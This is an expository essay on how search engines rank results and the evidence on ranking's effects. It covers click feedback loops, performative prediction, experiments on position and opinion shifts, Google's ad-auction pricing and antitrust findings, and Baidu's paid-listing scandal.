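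These gains are promising, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a correction has worked outside a simulation. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) says that current methods provide no quantitative measure of whether they have removed the bias. Expert grades are a doubtful substitute for such a measure. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) argues that clicks also reflect a page's authority, attractiveness and practical usefulness, especially for common queries, where many results match the words equally well. A correction that moved the ranking towards expert grades could lose some of this information.

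### Does search keep new pages down?

Before search engines learned much from clicks, researchers worried about a similar loop involving links. People find a page near the top of the results, some link to it from their own websites, and PageRank then moves it higher. A new page has no links, so few people find it and can link to it.

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, calculated how serious this could be. They defined a page's popularity P as the share of web users who like it, and its quality Q as the chance that someone who visits will like it. In their model, popularity grows at the rate

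dP/dt = c × P^k × (Q − P),

where c is a constant. The term P^k describes how visits depend on popularity, and Q − P is the room left for growth. If people find pages by following links at random, visits are proportional to popularity and k is 1. If everyone uses a search engine, k is 9/4. Cho and Roy got this number from data showing that clicks fall with the 3/2 power of a page's rank, and that rank falls with the 3/2 power of its PageRank. With k = 1, a page that 90% of users like gets nine times as many visits as one that 10% like. With k = 9/4, it gets 140 times as many.

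They then followed an excellent new page that one user in 100 million already liked. Under random surfing, it became popular in less than 25 units of time. Under search, it took 1,650 units, or 66 times as long. With search, the page at first gained admirers about two thousand times more slowly than under surfing, but its popularity rose almost instantly once it reached a reasonable rank.

The factor of 66 comes entirely from the model, but Cho and Roy also compared copies of 154 websites taken seven months apart. The most-linked 20% of pages gained about 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. This doesn't show that search was responsible, since popular pages also gain more links when people merely surf.

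Two years later, in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) compared incoming links with actual visits for 28,164 websites. If people found sites only by following links, a site with ten times as many links should have ten times the traffic. With Cho and Roy's exponent, it should have 178 times. Over much of the range, they found that traffic grew with roughly the 0.8 power of links, so a site with ten times as many links had about six times the traffic. Popular sites still received more visitors, but their advantage was smaller than either model predicted.

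They proposed that this happens because people search for different things. Cho and Roy had assumed that the search engine always returns the same pages in the same order, as it might for the single query "XML". Suppose an index has a million pages, and one of them ranks 50,000th by PageRank. If every query returned the whole list, almost nobody would find that page. But if a specific query matches only ten pages, including this one, an average of half a page will rank above it, so it will usually come first or second. *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, gives the general result. If each page has a probability h of matching a query, the top 1/h pages have about the same chance of a click, whatever their PageRank. When the researchers simulated searches using the range of result counts from 200,000 real queries,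 the model closely reproduced the observed traffic.

The traffic data are better evidence about the web as a whole than Cho and Roy's calculation, but they come from people who had installed a particular browser toolbar, and they include visits that had nothing to do with search. They also show how traffic was distributed at one time, not whether new sites were gaining traffic. The model assumes that an obscure page is as likely to match a query as a famous one.

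Both results can be right because they describe different kinds of competition. A new review of vacuum cleaners for homes with rabbits may have few rivals for that specific search and find readers quickly. For the query "vacuum cleaner", it competes with the same established pages every time, much as Cho and Roy assumed. Google's click table, Navboost, counts clicks separately for each query, so the variety of queries doesn't remove the advantage a page has where it already ranks first.

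In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues proposed partly randomising search results to give new pages a chance to be seen, because popularity is a poor measure of a page's quality when few people have visited it. This would also provide the random variation that a search engine needs to estimate position bias, but some users would see worse pages.

### Settling on the wrong order

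Both the click loop and the link loop are cases of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the theory. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. A prediction can also make itself less accurate. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and it fills up.

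Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whatever model the engineers choose. In performative prediction, deploying a model θ produces data D(θ), and engineers train the next model on those data:

θ_next = the model with the lowest loss on D(θ_current).

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model, but a stable model is not necessarily optimal. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that other model would produce.

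Naive retraining can make either order of the two vacuum cleaner reviews stable. With A on top, the best predictions are click rates of 30% for A and 18% for B, and ranking by them keeps A on top. With B on top, the best predictions are 36% for B and 15% for A, which keep B on top. Users are better served with B on top, with 51 clicks on relevant pages per hundred searches instead of 48, but engineers can't tell this from logs collected with A on top. They can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data, but to find out whether it is optimal, they need to know what would happen under models they have not deployed.

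Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which repeated retraining settles at a single stable point. Let ε be an upper limit on how much the data shift when the model changes, β an upper limit on how strongly the slope of the loss responds to changes in the data, and γ a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves. If these limits hold everywhere and εβ/γ is less than 1, each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most that ratio. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. The two reviews don't satisfy the conditions, because a tiny change in the scores can swap the pages and abruptly change the clicks, so the starting order decides where retraining ends up. Clicks in a real ranking system can jump in the same way wherever two pages have nearly equal scores, and the loss of a deep-learning model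 generally lacks the required curvature. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a search engine will settle, or that it would settle in the same place from a different start.

An optimal model is optimal only for the loss its designers chose. A model can lower its loss by learning what people already do, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Suppose engineers judge the two-page system by its expected squared error in predicting clicks. For a page with click rate p, the lowest possible error is p(1 − p). The two pages' errors add up to 0.3576 with A on top and 0.3579 with B on top, so this measure gives the engineers a very slight reason to put A, the worse review, on top.

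## How much does the order of results change what people click and believe?

People click mostly at the top of the results page. In *Foraging patterns in online searches*, Wang and Pleimling (2018) analysed 53.8 million Yahoo queries from 2010 and found that 75% of searches ended with a click on the first result and fewer than 0.2% ended below the tenth. On the Chinese search engine Sogou, 47% of searches in 2011 ended on the first result. Wang and Pleimling interpreted the small number of clicks per search as a sign that the search engines were efficient. But the logs don't record whether the last click answered the question, so they would look much the same if people took whatever came first. Experiments that secretly change the order can separate the two explanations.

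### Swapped results in the laboratory

For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues recorded where college students looked on the screen as each worked through ten search tasks on Google, and secretly rearranged some of the results pages. One group saw Google's normal order, a second saw the first two results swapped, and a third saw the results in reverse order. The students strongly favoured the higher links, even when the summaries of those links were less relevant to the task.

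Eye tracking shows that people click highly ranked results more often even when they have also looked at a more relevant summary elsewhere on the page. Researchers call this trust bias. The examination model leaves it out, because it assumes that users choose only on relevance among the results they have looked at. Trust bias therefore distorts corrections that divide clicks by the chance that somebody looked. In the earlier example of two vacuum cleaner reviews, 60% of users looked at page A in first place and it satisfied half of them, which gave it a click rate of 30%. If trust in the top position raised that rate by a fifth, to 36%, dividing by 0.6 would give A a relevance of 0.6 instead of 0.5. That equals page B's true relevance, so the correction would no longer put the better review ahead.

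Clicks also depend on the competition, because people accept a less relevant result when the others on the page are worse.

The students examined the rearranged results more carefully but still did worse than students who saw the normal order. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) found a similar effect when they placed the result people needed at different positions on the first page. When it was low on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for information rather than a particular website.

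These experiments show that order affects choices even when the pages stay the same. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect in everyday search, because the students were answering assigned questions in a laboratory. Habits may also have changed since then. The eye-tracking study *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* revisited Pan and colleagues' question and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

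### Measuring the power to redirect people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a general measure of how far a platform can change what its users do. Performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that the platform could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the set of users and F is the set of changes that the platform could make. For each user u, z(u) is what she does now and z_f(u) is what she would do after change f. The function dist measures how different the two are, E averages over chance, and the sum runs over all users. The definition doesn't involve prices, market shares or the platform's intentions. An investigator must choose which changes and which behaviour to count, and the result depends on those choices.

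For a search engine, the behaviour might be whether a user clicks a particular page, and the change might be a swap of the first two results. In the vacuum cleaner example, page A gets clicks in 30% of searches when it comes first and in 15% when it comes second, so performative power is at least 0.15. It could be higher, because another change might have a larger effect, and because opposite changes by different users partly cancel out in an average. If the swap made 20 users in a hundred stop clicking page A and five others start, the click rate would fall by 15 points even though 25 users had changed their behaviour.

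Hardt and colleagues prove that the effect of position is always a lower bound of this kind, as long as one user's results don't affect another user's clicks. This assumption is safe over a few days, but the data loop makes it doubtful over months. An experiment that randomly swaps results for a few people doesn't capture that loop.

A firm with little performative power gains little by steering its users instead of learning what they already do. In the theoretical market that Hardt and colleagues studied, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two competing firms with interchangeable services have none. Real search engines are not interchangeable, so a single rival like Bing wouldn't reduce Google's power to zero. Performative power can help or harm people. A search engine uses the same power whether it moves a dangerous medical page from first place to fifth or buries a competitor.

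### A test on live search pages

Only Google can change its ranking, but a browser extension can change how the results appear to a user. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt wrote such an extension, called Powermeter, for *An engine not a camera* (2024). When a participant entered a query on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random, moved or hid the relevant items and then showed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. If a participant repeated a query or reloaded the page, the extension kept the same arrangement. It recorded the position of each click but not the query or the website.

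Eighty-five people used the extension between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers discarded data from each person's first four days, in case thinking about the experiment changed how they behaved, and removed clicks on pages the extension couldn't read reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

With Google's own order, the first organic result received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it to second place, it received 24%. The page and the query were equally good in both cases, so the change in position caused the 19-point loss. Moving the result to third place reduced its share of clicks by 27 points. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the clicks the result would otherwise have received.

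| Change to the results page | Google searches included | Result affected | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap results 1 and 2 | All | First | 44% |
| Swap results 1 and 3 | All | First | About 63% |
| Swap results 2 and 3 | All | Second | 39% |
| Add shopping box | Those with a shopping box | First | 23% |
| Add shopping box and advertisements | Those with a shopping box | First | 44% |
| Add shopping box, swap 1 and 2 | Those with a shopping box | First | 53% |
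| Add shopping box and advertisements, swap 1 and 2 | Those with a shopping box | First | 66% |

Powermeter couldn't add anything to a page, so the researchers estimated the effect of adding a shopping box, which displays products with pictures, by hiding existing boxes for some searches. They then compared the clicks with those on the normal page.

The largest figure in the table, a 66% loss of clicks, combines the effect of ranking a page one place lower with that of adding advertisements and shopping boxes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in their survey, describe it as the result of consistently ranking a page lower, but in the experiment a one-place drop alone reduced clicks by 44%. The two kinds of change seem to combine roughly as if each acted separately. If each removes 44% of the clicks, 56% of 56%, or 31%, remain, a loss of 69%. The 66% estimate also rests on much less data than the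 others, because only 3.2% of the clicks, about 1,500 spread over seven arrangements, came from pages that would normally have a shopping box.

The result that the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so a naive learner would tend to keep it first, whichever result it was. But Google's original first result got more clicks in first place than its original second or third result did when moved there. Users were responding to relevance as well as position, and Google's order contained some information about relevance.

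The effect of a swap was larger for queries with more matching pages. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that such queries have several results of similar quality, so the order matters more. But they did not assign queries to people at random, and queries with many matches may differ in other ways. The effect also looked larger on Bing, but that estimate comes from only about 600 queries.

The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, and they were aware that the extension was part of an experiment on search. Because it ran in Chrome on a computer, the experiment provides little evidence about searches on phones. It also recorded only searches that led to a click, so it doesn't show how often a worse order made people give up. But people made these searches for their own purposes, so the experiment is much better evidence of the size of the effect than the laboratory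 studies. In its case against Google over shopping results, the European Commission separately reported a similar loss for British users when a result fell by two places, which gives some reassurance about the sample.

An experiment with larger changes might not have worked. One on Bing, also part of the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because it made the results noticeably worse. Powermeter used small changes partly for this reason, and test users gave no sign of noticing them. The measured effect therefore depends on users trusting an order that is normally good. If a search engine put poor pages first for months, people might learn to look further down or go elsewhere, and the engine would have less power to redirect them.

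### What the click effect means for a business

The Google Shopping case shows how a change to the results page can affect other businesses. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in its organic results while showing its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

In a thought experiment, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a rival website that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them when it is one of the first two organic results. If Google can take away up to 66% of the clicks on the first result, and somewhat less on the second, they estimate an average loss across the two positions of 0.8 × 66%, or about 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 53%, or about 30%, of the site's total traffic.

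The same calculation gives about 20% for a one-place drop alone and about 24% for a drop and a shopping box with no change in advertisements, which is closer to the conduct in the European case. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of any real company, but they show why a high share of searches matters. If Google supplied only a tenth of the site's visitors, the same change in ranking would redirect about 3% of its traffic.

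Position matters less in the best-known estimate for advertisements, which Hardt and colleagues took from a 2015 study by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. The study used a regression discontinuity design, comparing advertisements that only just won a higher slot with similar ones that only just missed it. Advertisements in the second slot averaged 23.3 clicks per thousand impressions, and being in the first slot added 4.8, an increase of 21%.

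On the same basis, moving Google's top organic result from second place to first increased its share of clicks by 79%, from 24% to 43%. The two studies used different data from different years, so the gap between 21% for advertisements and 79% for organic results may not be due only to the type of result. Still, it shows that an estimate of the effect of being first in one part of the page can't safely be applied to another.

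### From clicks to opinions

A person who clicks a page may not believe it. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson ran the best-known experiments on whether rankings change beliefs, five in all, with 4,556 people in the United States and India. In 2015 they named the result the search engine manipulation effect (SEME).

The participants, all undecided voters, read short descriptions of two candidates, rated how much they liked and trusted each, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on a mock search engine, which offered 30 results on five pages, all linking to real web pages from a past election. Every group got the same results, but one saw the pages favouring candidate A first, another saw those favouring candidate B first, and a third saw them in an order that favoured neither. Afterwards, the participants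 answered the same questions again.

The design isolates the effect of order well. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, and different groups saw rankings that favoured opposite candidates. If the 30 pages had simply made candidate A look better to everyone, people shown the ranking that favoured B would also have moved towards A, offsetting the apparent effect of the ranking that favoured A.

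Opinions moved towards the candidate whom the ranking favoured. Epstein and Robertson measured the shift in votes with a statistic called vote manipulation power (VMP):

VMP = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before.

Suppose 50 people in a hundred support the favoured candidate before searching and 72 support them afterwards. The VMP is 22/50, or 44%, although the net change is 22 people in a hundred. In the American experiments, the number of supporters rose by between 37% and 63%. From an even split, that would give between 68 and 82 supporters in a hundred.

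With an even split at the start, a VMP of 80% would be a net change of 40 people in a hundred. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, says that biased results can shift the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", which could be read as the share of voters who changed their minds. The 80% also applies only to some demographic groups, according to *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication of the original work. Researchers who compare many small groups will usually find a few with unusually large shifts, partly by chance, so the figures for whole samples are more reliable.

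*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes one such experiment in more detail. Its 208 participants used the standard biased rankings, and the VMP was 44.1%. On average, they searched for about four minutes and opened about four results. Their average impression of the favoured candidate barely changed, from 7.10 to 6.90, but their impression of the opponent fell from 7.07 to 4.42. Their trust in the two candidates changed in a similar way. The ranking seems to have worked mainly by lowering people's opinion of the opponent, perhaps because pages that support one candidate often attack the other. Milder pages might therefore produce a smaller effect. With an answer box above the results, the VMP was 48.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but people opened about a fifth fewer results.

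In the large American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, only 8.6% recognised the bias. Placing one page that favoured the other candidate in third or fourth position could hide the bias from nearly everyone and still produce a shift.

People who noticed that the results favoured a candidate shifted further than the rest, 45% against 36%. The replication paper concludes from this that awareness doesn't necessarily protect people. But only about 180 people noticed, and they were not randomly selected. They may have noticed because they read more of the results, which would also have exposed them to more of the arguments. A better test is to warn some people and not others. In a later experiment with nearly 4,000 people, shortly before the 2015 British election, alerts about biased rankings reduced the effect, as did changing the order.

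Epstein's group explains SEME as a habit people learn from using search engines. Most queries ask for simple facts, and the correct answer is usually at the top, so people learn to trust high results. They then do the same with questions such as which guitar is best, where no result is correct in the same sense. This fits what Pan and colleagues saw in their students. It would also mean that a search engine gains influence over people's opinions by answering factual questions accurately.

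### How strong is the evidence from replications?

The same research group has repeated and extended the experiment many times. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes itself as the thirteenth study in the series. The effect also appears outside politics. In one experiment, biased results shifted opinions about fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, by 33.9%.

So many similar results make it unlikely that the original finding was a fluke. The group's papers also cite partial and full replications outside its own experiments. But the group's studies share much of their method, so they are weaker evidence on whether that method exaggerates the effect. Participants answer the same question before and after reading one-sided pages, all within half an hour, and may guess what the researchers expect. A similar result from a team that used a different mock search engine and was prepared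 to find no effect would be stronger evidence than another study in the series.

The laboratory rankings were also much more lopsided than a typical results page. Everybody could reach all 30 pages, but someone who opened only four would mostly read whichever side was ranked first. Because the comparison is between two extreme orders, it estimates something close to the largest effect that order alone could have with those pages. Powermeter, by contrast, made changes that a search engine might make in an ordinary update. Swapping the first two results took about 19 clicks in a hundred away from the page that had been ranked first. Most users would have opened the same page in either order, so the swap could have changed their opinions only through the titles and summaries.

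Participants in the standard experiments answered the second set of questions immediately after searching, so any shift measured then could disappear after a conversation with a friend or a week of other news. Epstein's group replies that real users see results repeatedly. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces increasingly large shifts, and *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* looks at the effect of seeing the same bias on several platforms. These are sensible extensions, but they address whether exposures add up, not how quickly the effect fades between them. Whether a year of slightly biased results would have a large effect or almost none depends on how quickly it fades.

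### From a mock search engine to an election

Epstein has argued that search rankings could change the outcome of more than a quarter of national elections. Google rejected his argument in a 2015 Politico article headlined "A Flawed Elections Conspiracy Theory". He has also claimed that Google used its influence to help Hillary Clinton in the 2016 US presidential election. The experiments show what a biased ranking could do, but they don't support the accusation against Google, because the researchers created the bias themselves.

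Epstein replies that this kind of influence leaves little evidence because results pages appear briefly and then disappear. That is a good reason for outside researchers to save what real users see, but missing evidence can't show that manipulation took place. His argument also doesn't depend entirely on a plot. Rankings could favour one side because a campaign is better at search engine optimisation or because an employee with enough access interferes with them, and voters would see the same pages in either case.

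His stronger point is that a candidate can answer an opponent's misleading television advertisement with another advertisement, but can't answer a search ranking in the same way, because only the search engine controls it. Candidates can still reach voters through other media, though, which the standard experiment leaves out.

The Indian experiment came closer to real conditions. It involved about 2,000 undecided voters during the 2014 parliamentary election, when they already knew the candidates and were exposed to many campaign messages. Rankings still increased support for the favoured candidate by about 20%, compared with 37% to 63% in the American experiments. The lower figure is consistent with rankings having less influence on people who have other information. But the experiments also differed in country, candidates and participants, so comparing them can't establish how much of the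 reduction was due to prior knowledge.

Estimating the effect on an election from a VMP requires several more numbers. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided and evenly split between two candidates. If they all use a search engine with a strongly biased ranking, and the VMP is 44%, the favoured candidate's support within this group rises from 5% to 7.2% of the electorate and the opponent's falls to 2.8%, a lead of 4.4 points. If only half of them look up the candidates, and half of the shift lasts until polling day, the lead is 1.1 points. With the Indian VMP of 20%, it is 0.5 points under the same assumptions.

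Half a point could decide some close elections. But the calculation assumes that the search engine shows every undecided voter an order as one-sided as the one in the laboratory. Audits and field studies of the news that people see are needed to check whether real rankings are nearly as one-sided. Outside the laboratory, the effect probably works in the same direction for people who know little about a subject and are about to make up their minds. It is probably smaller, though, because most corrections for real conditions would reduce it.

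A browser extension like Powermeter could provide a more direct test. Volunteers could agree to see slightly different orders of results for political queries over several weeks, then answer questions about their opinions a month later. This would require many more people. Eighty-five participants were enough to detect a 19-point change because they supplied tens of thousands of clicks, but each person has only one vote. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 10,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in voting.

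## How does advertising revenue feed back into search?

A search engine that can move clicks from one page to another could also move them towards advertisements. Google earns money when a user clicks an advertisement, and nothing directly when she clicks an organic result. If the first organic result takes our cat owner straight to a good vacuum cleaner, Google misses the money it might have earned from an advertising click. But because the search went well, she may use Google again next week. Which effect matters more depends on what an advertising click is worth and on how many users would leave if the results got worse.

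### How the auction works

Google sells advertising slots by auction, in the moment between a query and its results page. Each advertiser names the most it will pay for a click, and pays only if somebody clicks. In its simplest form, the auction ranks advertisements by

score = bid × predicted click-through rate.

The most that Google can expect to earn from showing an advertisement once is the advertiser's bid per click multiplied by the estimated chance of a click. Each winner pays the lowest price that keeps its place, for example when three sellers of vacuum cleaners bid on the same query.

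| Bid per click | Predicted click-through rate | Score | Place | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 2% | 0.08 | Second | $3.00 |
| $3 | 5% | 0.15 | First | $1.60 |
| $2 | 3% | 0.06 | Third | Google's minimum |

The $3 bidder comes first because users are more likely to click its advertisement. It needs a score of at least 0.08 to stay there, so at a click rate of 5% it pays 0.08/0.05 = $1.60 per click. The $4 bidder needs a score of at least 0.06 to stay second, so at a click rate of 2% it pays 0.06/0.02 = $3.00 per click, almost twice as much for a lower position.

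Google also gains from ranking ads by score. With only one slot, ranking by bid would give it to the $4 bidder, who would pay $3.00 a click for 20 clicks per thousand searches, or $60. Ranking by score would give it to the $3 bidder, who would pay $1.60 a click for 50 clicks, or $80.

The formula that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in Google's documents has one more term:

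LTV = bid × pCTR − β.

LTV is the advertisement's long-term value, and pCTR is its predicted click-through rate. β, for "blindness", estimates how the advertisement will affect people's willingness to look at advertisements in future. If the $3 bidder's advertisement had a β of 0.08 and the others had a β of zero, its value would fall to 0.07 and it would lose first place. Google therefore makes some allowance for annoying its users, at least to the extent that the annoyance would reduce later clicks on advertisements.

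Google learns the predicted rate from which advertisements people click and which they scroll past, so its advertising system has its own data loop, with the same difficulty in separating an advertisement's appeal from its position. A higher predicted rate can also lower the price an advertiser pays. If the $3 bidder exaggerated how well its machine handles cat hair, and its predicted rate rose from 5% to 8%, it would pay $1.00 a click instead of $1.60. Google also considers the quality of the advertiser's website, which may remove some of this reward for exaggeration.

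### How Google raised its prices

Because Google's prediction helps set the price, Google can charge more without any advertiser changing its bid. The court described three ways to do this, which Google employees called "pricing knobs".

The first, squashing, raises the runner-up's predicted click rate. If Google treats the $4 bidder's rate as 3% instead of 2%, that bidder's score rises to 0.12, and the $3 bidder has to pay 0.12/0.05 = $2.40 to stay first. The ads stay in the same order, but the top click costs 50% more. A Google executive testified that the main purpose was to give smaller advertisers a chance against a few large ones. But after Google introduced squashing, about 95% of queries still showed the same ads, and Google described the result in its documents as "desirable" when prices rose.

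In 2017, Google introduced format pricing, which charged advertisers for adding extra links and text to their ads. These additions had at first been free. Employees wrote that they had "no way to say what formats should cost", so they looked for the price advertisers would be willing to pay. In one experiment, Google sharply raised format prices for 15% of advertisers for six weeks, and half of the initial gain in revenue remained after those advertisers adjusted their bids. Format pricing eventually brought in about 20% of Google's text ad revenue.

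In 2019 Google switched to a randomised auction, which sometimes swaps the scores of the top two bidders. So by February 2020, according to the court, an advertiser had to bid 370% more than the runner-up to be sure of first place. Tests before the launch predicted that the price of a top-slot click would rise by 5.91% on computers and tablets and 4.85% on phones, and that 40% to 50% of the gain would last.

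Google also brought more bidders into each auction by gradually loosening the match between search queries and the keywords advertisers bid on. When it began to include misspellings, advertisers responsible for about a quarter of its advertising revenue declined, and in 2014 it removed the option to opt out. In the example above, a fourth seller with a score of 0.10 would raise the winner's price from $1.60 to $2.00.

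Google made these changes slowly enough for advertisers to miss them. One document called a 10% rise in click prices "safe" because prices often moved that much from week to week. In Google's research, 85% of advertisers who noticed a change attributed it to themselves, their competitors or the season. When revenue fell short of its targets, Google could declare a "Code Yellow", in which launching price changes became a top priority. Search revenue grew by about 20% a year from 2010 to 2018.

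Google replied that advertisers were getting more for their money. The click-through rate on its advertisements had risen from about 10% in 2011 to more than 30% in 2021, so the price might have fallen after adjusting for quality. The court accepted that more clicks could mean better advertisements, but noted that people had also begun to shop online more and search on phones. It gave more weight to internal documents, which showed employees trying to find out how much more advertisers would pay, with little attention to rivals' prices. It concluded that Google had monopoly power over text advertisements on general search engines and had used it to charge more than a competitive market would allow. It found no such power in the wider market for search advertising, which includes sites like Amazon.

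These findings concern what advertisers pay. The three methods don't change the order of the organic results, but they raise the value of an ad click, so a search engine gives up more revenue when a user finds the answer in an organic result first.

### When would worse results pay?

Google's founders saw this conflict before they had advertisers. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They had noticed that a major search engine did not return an airline's home page when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement on that query, which it would not have needed on a better search engine. For the query "cellular phone", their own prototype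 returned a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that a company selling phone advertisements could justify such a result to its advertisers. They also thought users would tolerate a small bias because even experts find it hard to judge a search engine.

Economists have since worked out when this reasoning holds. In *Search Engines: Left Side Quality versus Right Side Profits* (2013), Alexander White modelled a search engine whose organic results attract users but also compete with its advertisements. Suppose it earns $100 from a thousand commercial searches, and better organic results would reduce its advertising clicks by a tenth. It would then earn $90 per thousand and need about 11% more searches to make up the loss. If users can easily switch between search engines, the improvement may attract that many. A company that already has 90% of the market has few searches to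 gain from rivals, so its main reason to improve is to keep the ones it has.

In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (2011), Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien studied a different reason an intermediary, such as a search engine or a shopping mall, may send people past a shop they didn't ask for on the way to the one they want. Suppose a search engine earns ten cents for each visit to a shop. If it sends 100 users directly to the right shop, it earns $10. If it sends them through another shop first, and 20 give up before visiting either, the other 80 make two visits each and it earns $16. In this example, the detour earns more as long as fewer than half of the users leave. Hagiu and Jullien found a second motive, which is that diverting customers can change the prices shops choose.

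The bias can also favour sites with fewer advertisements. Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor, in *Integration and Search Engine Bias* (2014), modelled a search engine that competes with websites for the same advertisers. If a vacuum cleaner company can reach our cat owner through a banner on a review site, it will pay less to reach her on the results page. The search engine therefore has a reason to send her to sites with fewer advertisements, which she may well prefer. If the search engine buys a review site, it has a reason to favour that site over others. But each additional user is then worth more to it, which gives it a reason to attract users with better results, so the purchase can either increase or reduce the bias.

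In a later paper, *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019), de Cornière and Taylor found that the harm depends on how the favoured seller makes its money. If it earns more by offering customers a better deal, the extra traffic can encourage it to improve its offer, and users may end up better off. Users lose if the seller earns more by giving them a worse deal, such as a higher price.

In 2020 Google ran an experiment that bears on these models, although it had another purpose. The company studied what would happen if it weakened large parts of its ranking system, including Navboost, for about three months. Quality fell by one point on the information satisfaction scale, roughly twice the effect of removing Wikipedia. Search revenue fell by 0.66% to 0.99%. The court treated this as evidence of monopoly power, because Google could make its product noticeably worse and keep almost all of its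 revenue.

The same figures are evidence against the simplest version of Brin and Page's warning, because worse results lost money. On Google's 2021 advertising revenue of $146 billion, a loss of that size would be about $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year. But Google made the ranking worse in general. A search engine that wanted to sell more clicks would weaken only the organic results that compete with advertisements, and the experiment doesn't show what that would earn. The experiment also lasted only three months, a short time for people to change their habits. Pandu Nayak warned that a larger drop in quality might drive away disproportionately more traffic.

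### Does advertising change Google's organic results?

Google says that buying advertisements has no effect on a site's organic ranking. The trial record mostly supports this narrow claim. The ranking signals that Google's engineers described use clicks, links, words and raters' judgements, and none of them uses what a site spends on advertising. The documents show that when Google needed more revenue, its advertising staff adjusted the ad auction. The court did not find that anyone could buy a higher organic position. However, the case was about contracts and competition, and nobody fully audited the ranking system to check whether buying advertisements affects it.

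Organic results can lose readers even when they are ranked separately from advertisements. In the Powermeter experiment, a shopping box and advertisements together reduced clicks on the first organic result by about the same share as moving it down one place. Text advertisements also look much like organic results apart from their label. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, wrote to search companies that the features distinguishing the two had become less noticeable.

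Brin and Page's airline bought an advertisement on its own name. A company today may do the same because a competitor could otherwise appear above it. The older search engine seemed to hide the airline's page, whereas Google usually puts the right site at the top of the organic results, but the company may still pay for a visitor who was already looking for it. In 2020 Google used several pricing knobs to raise prices on such navigational queries, and planned to spread the increase over 18 months.

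The Google Shopping case in Europe is the clearest evidence that a commercial interest has affected organic results, although nobody had paid Google for the ranking at issue. The case fits de Cornière and Taylor's account of a search engine that owns one of the competing sites better than the fear that advertisers buy organic positions.

These incentives apply most directly to the 20% or so of queries that are commercial. On the rest, Google has no advertising clicks to protect, and worse results would only give people a reason to search less. Advertiser influence therefore explains little about how Google ranks pages about an election or a homework question. But if the share is the same today, Google still handles about a trillion commercial queries a year.

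Google classes a query as commercial if an advertiser is willing to pay for it, whether or not the searcher sees it that way. Someone who asks about a cancer treatment is probably not shopping the way the cat owner is, but if a clinic bids on the words, the query is among the 20% that count as commercial.

### Baidu and the death of Wei Zexi

Wei Zexi, a student in Xi'an, China, had synovial sarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer. When his family searched for treatment on Baidu, China's largest search engine, a military police hospital in Beijing that offered an experimental immunotherapy appeared near the top of the results. They spent more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on the treatment, but it didn't work. Wei later learned that hospitals abroad had stopped using the technique, and he described his experience in a post on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. He died in April 2016, at 21.

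The hospital had paid for its position. Baidu mixed paid listings with other results and marked them with a small label meaning "promotion", which many users did not recognise as advertising. After a public outcry, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, led an investigation. It reported in May 2016 that the paid listing had influenced Wei's choice, that Baidu gave too much weight to price in ranking such listings, and that it didn't label them clearly enough.

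The regulator ordered Baidu to rank paid listings mainly by the advertiser's credibility, to mark them clearly and to limit them to 30% of a results page. Baidu said it had removed 126 million promotional listings from 2,518 medical institutions, and promised a fund of one billion yuan for users who suffered losses through paid listings. Later that year, new national rules classified paid search results as advertising and required search engines to distinguish them clearly from organic results. Baidu's revenue in the third quarter of 2016 was slightly lower than a year earlier, which suggests that the changes reduced its income.

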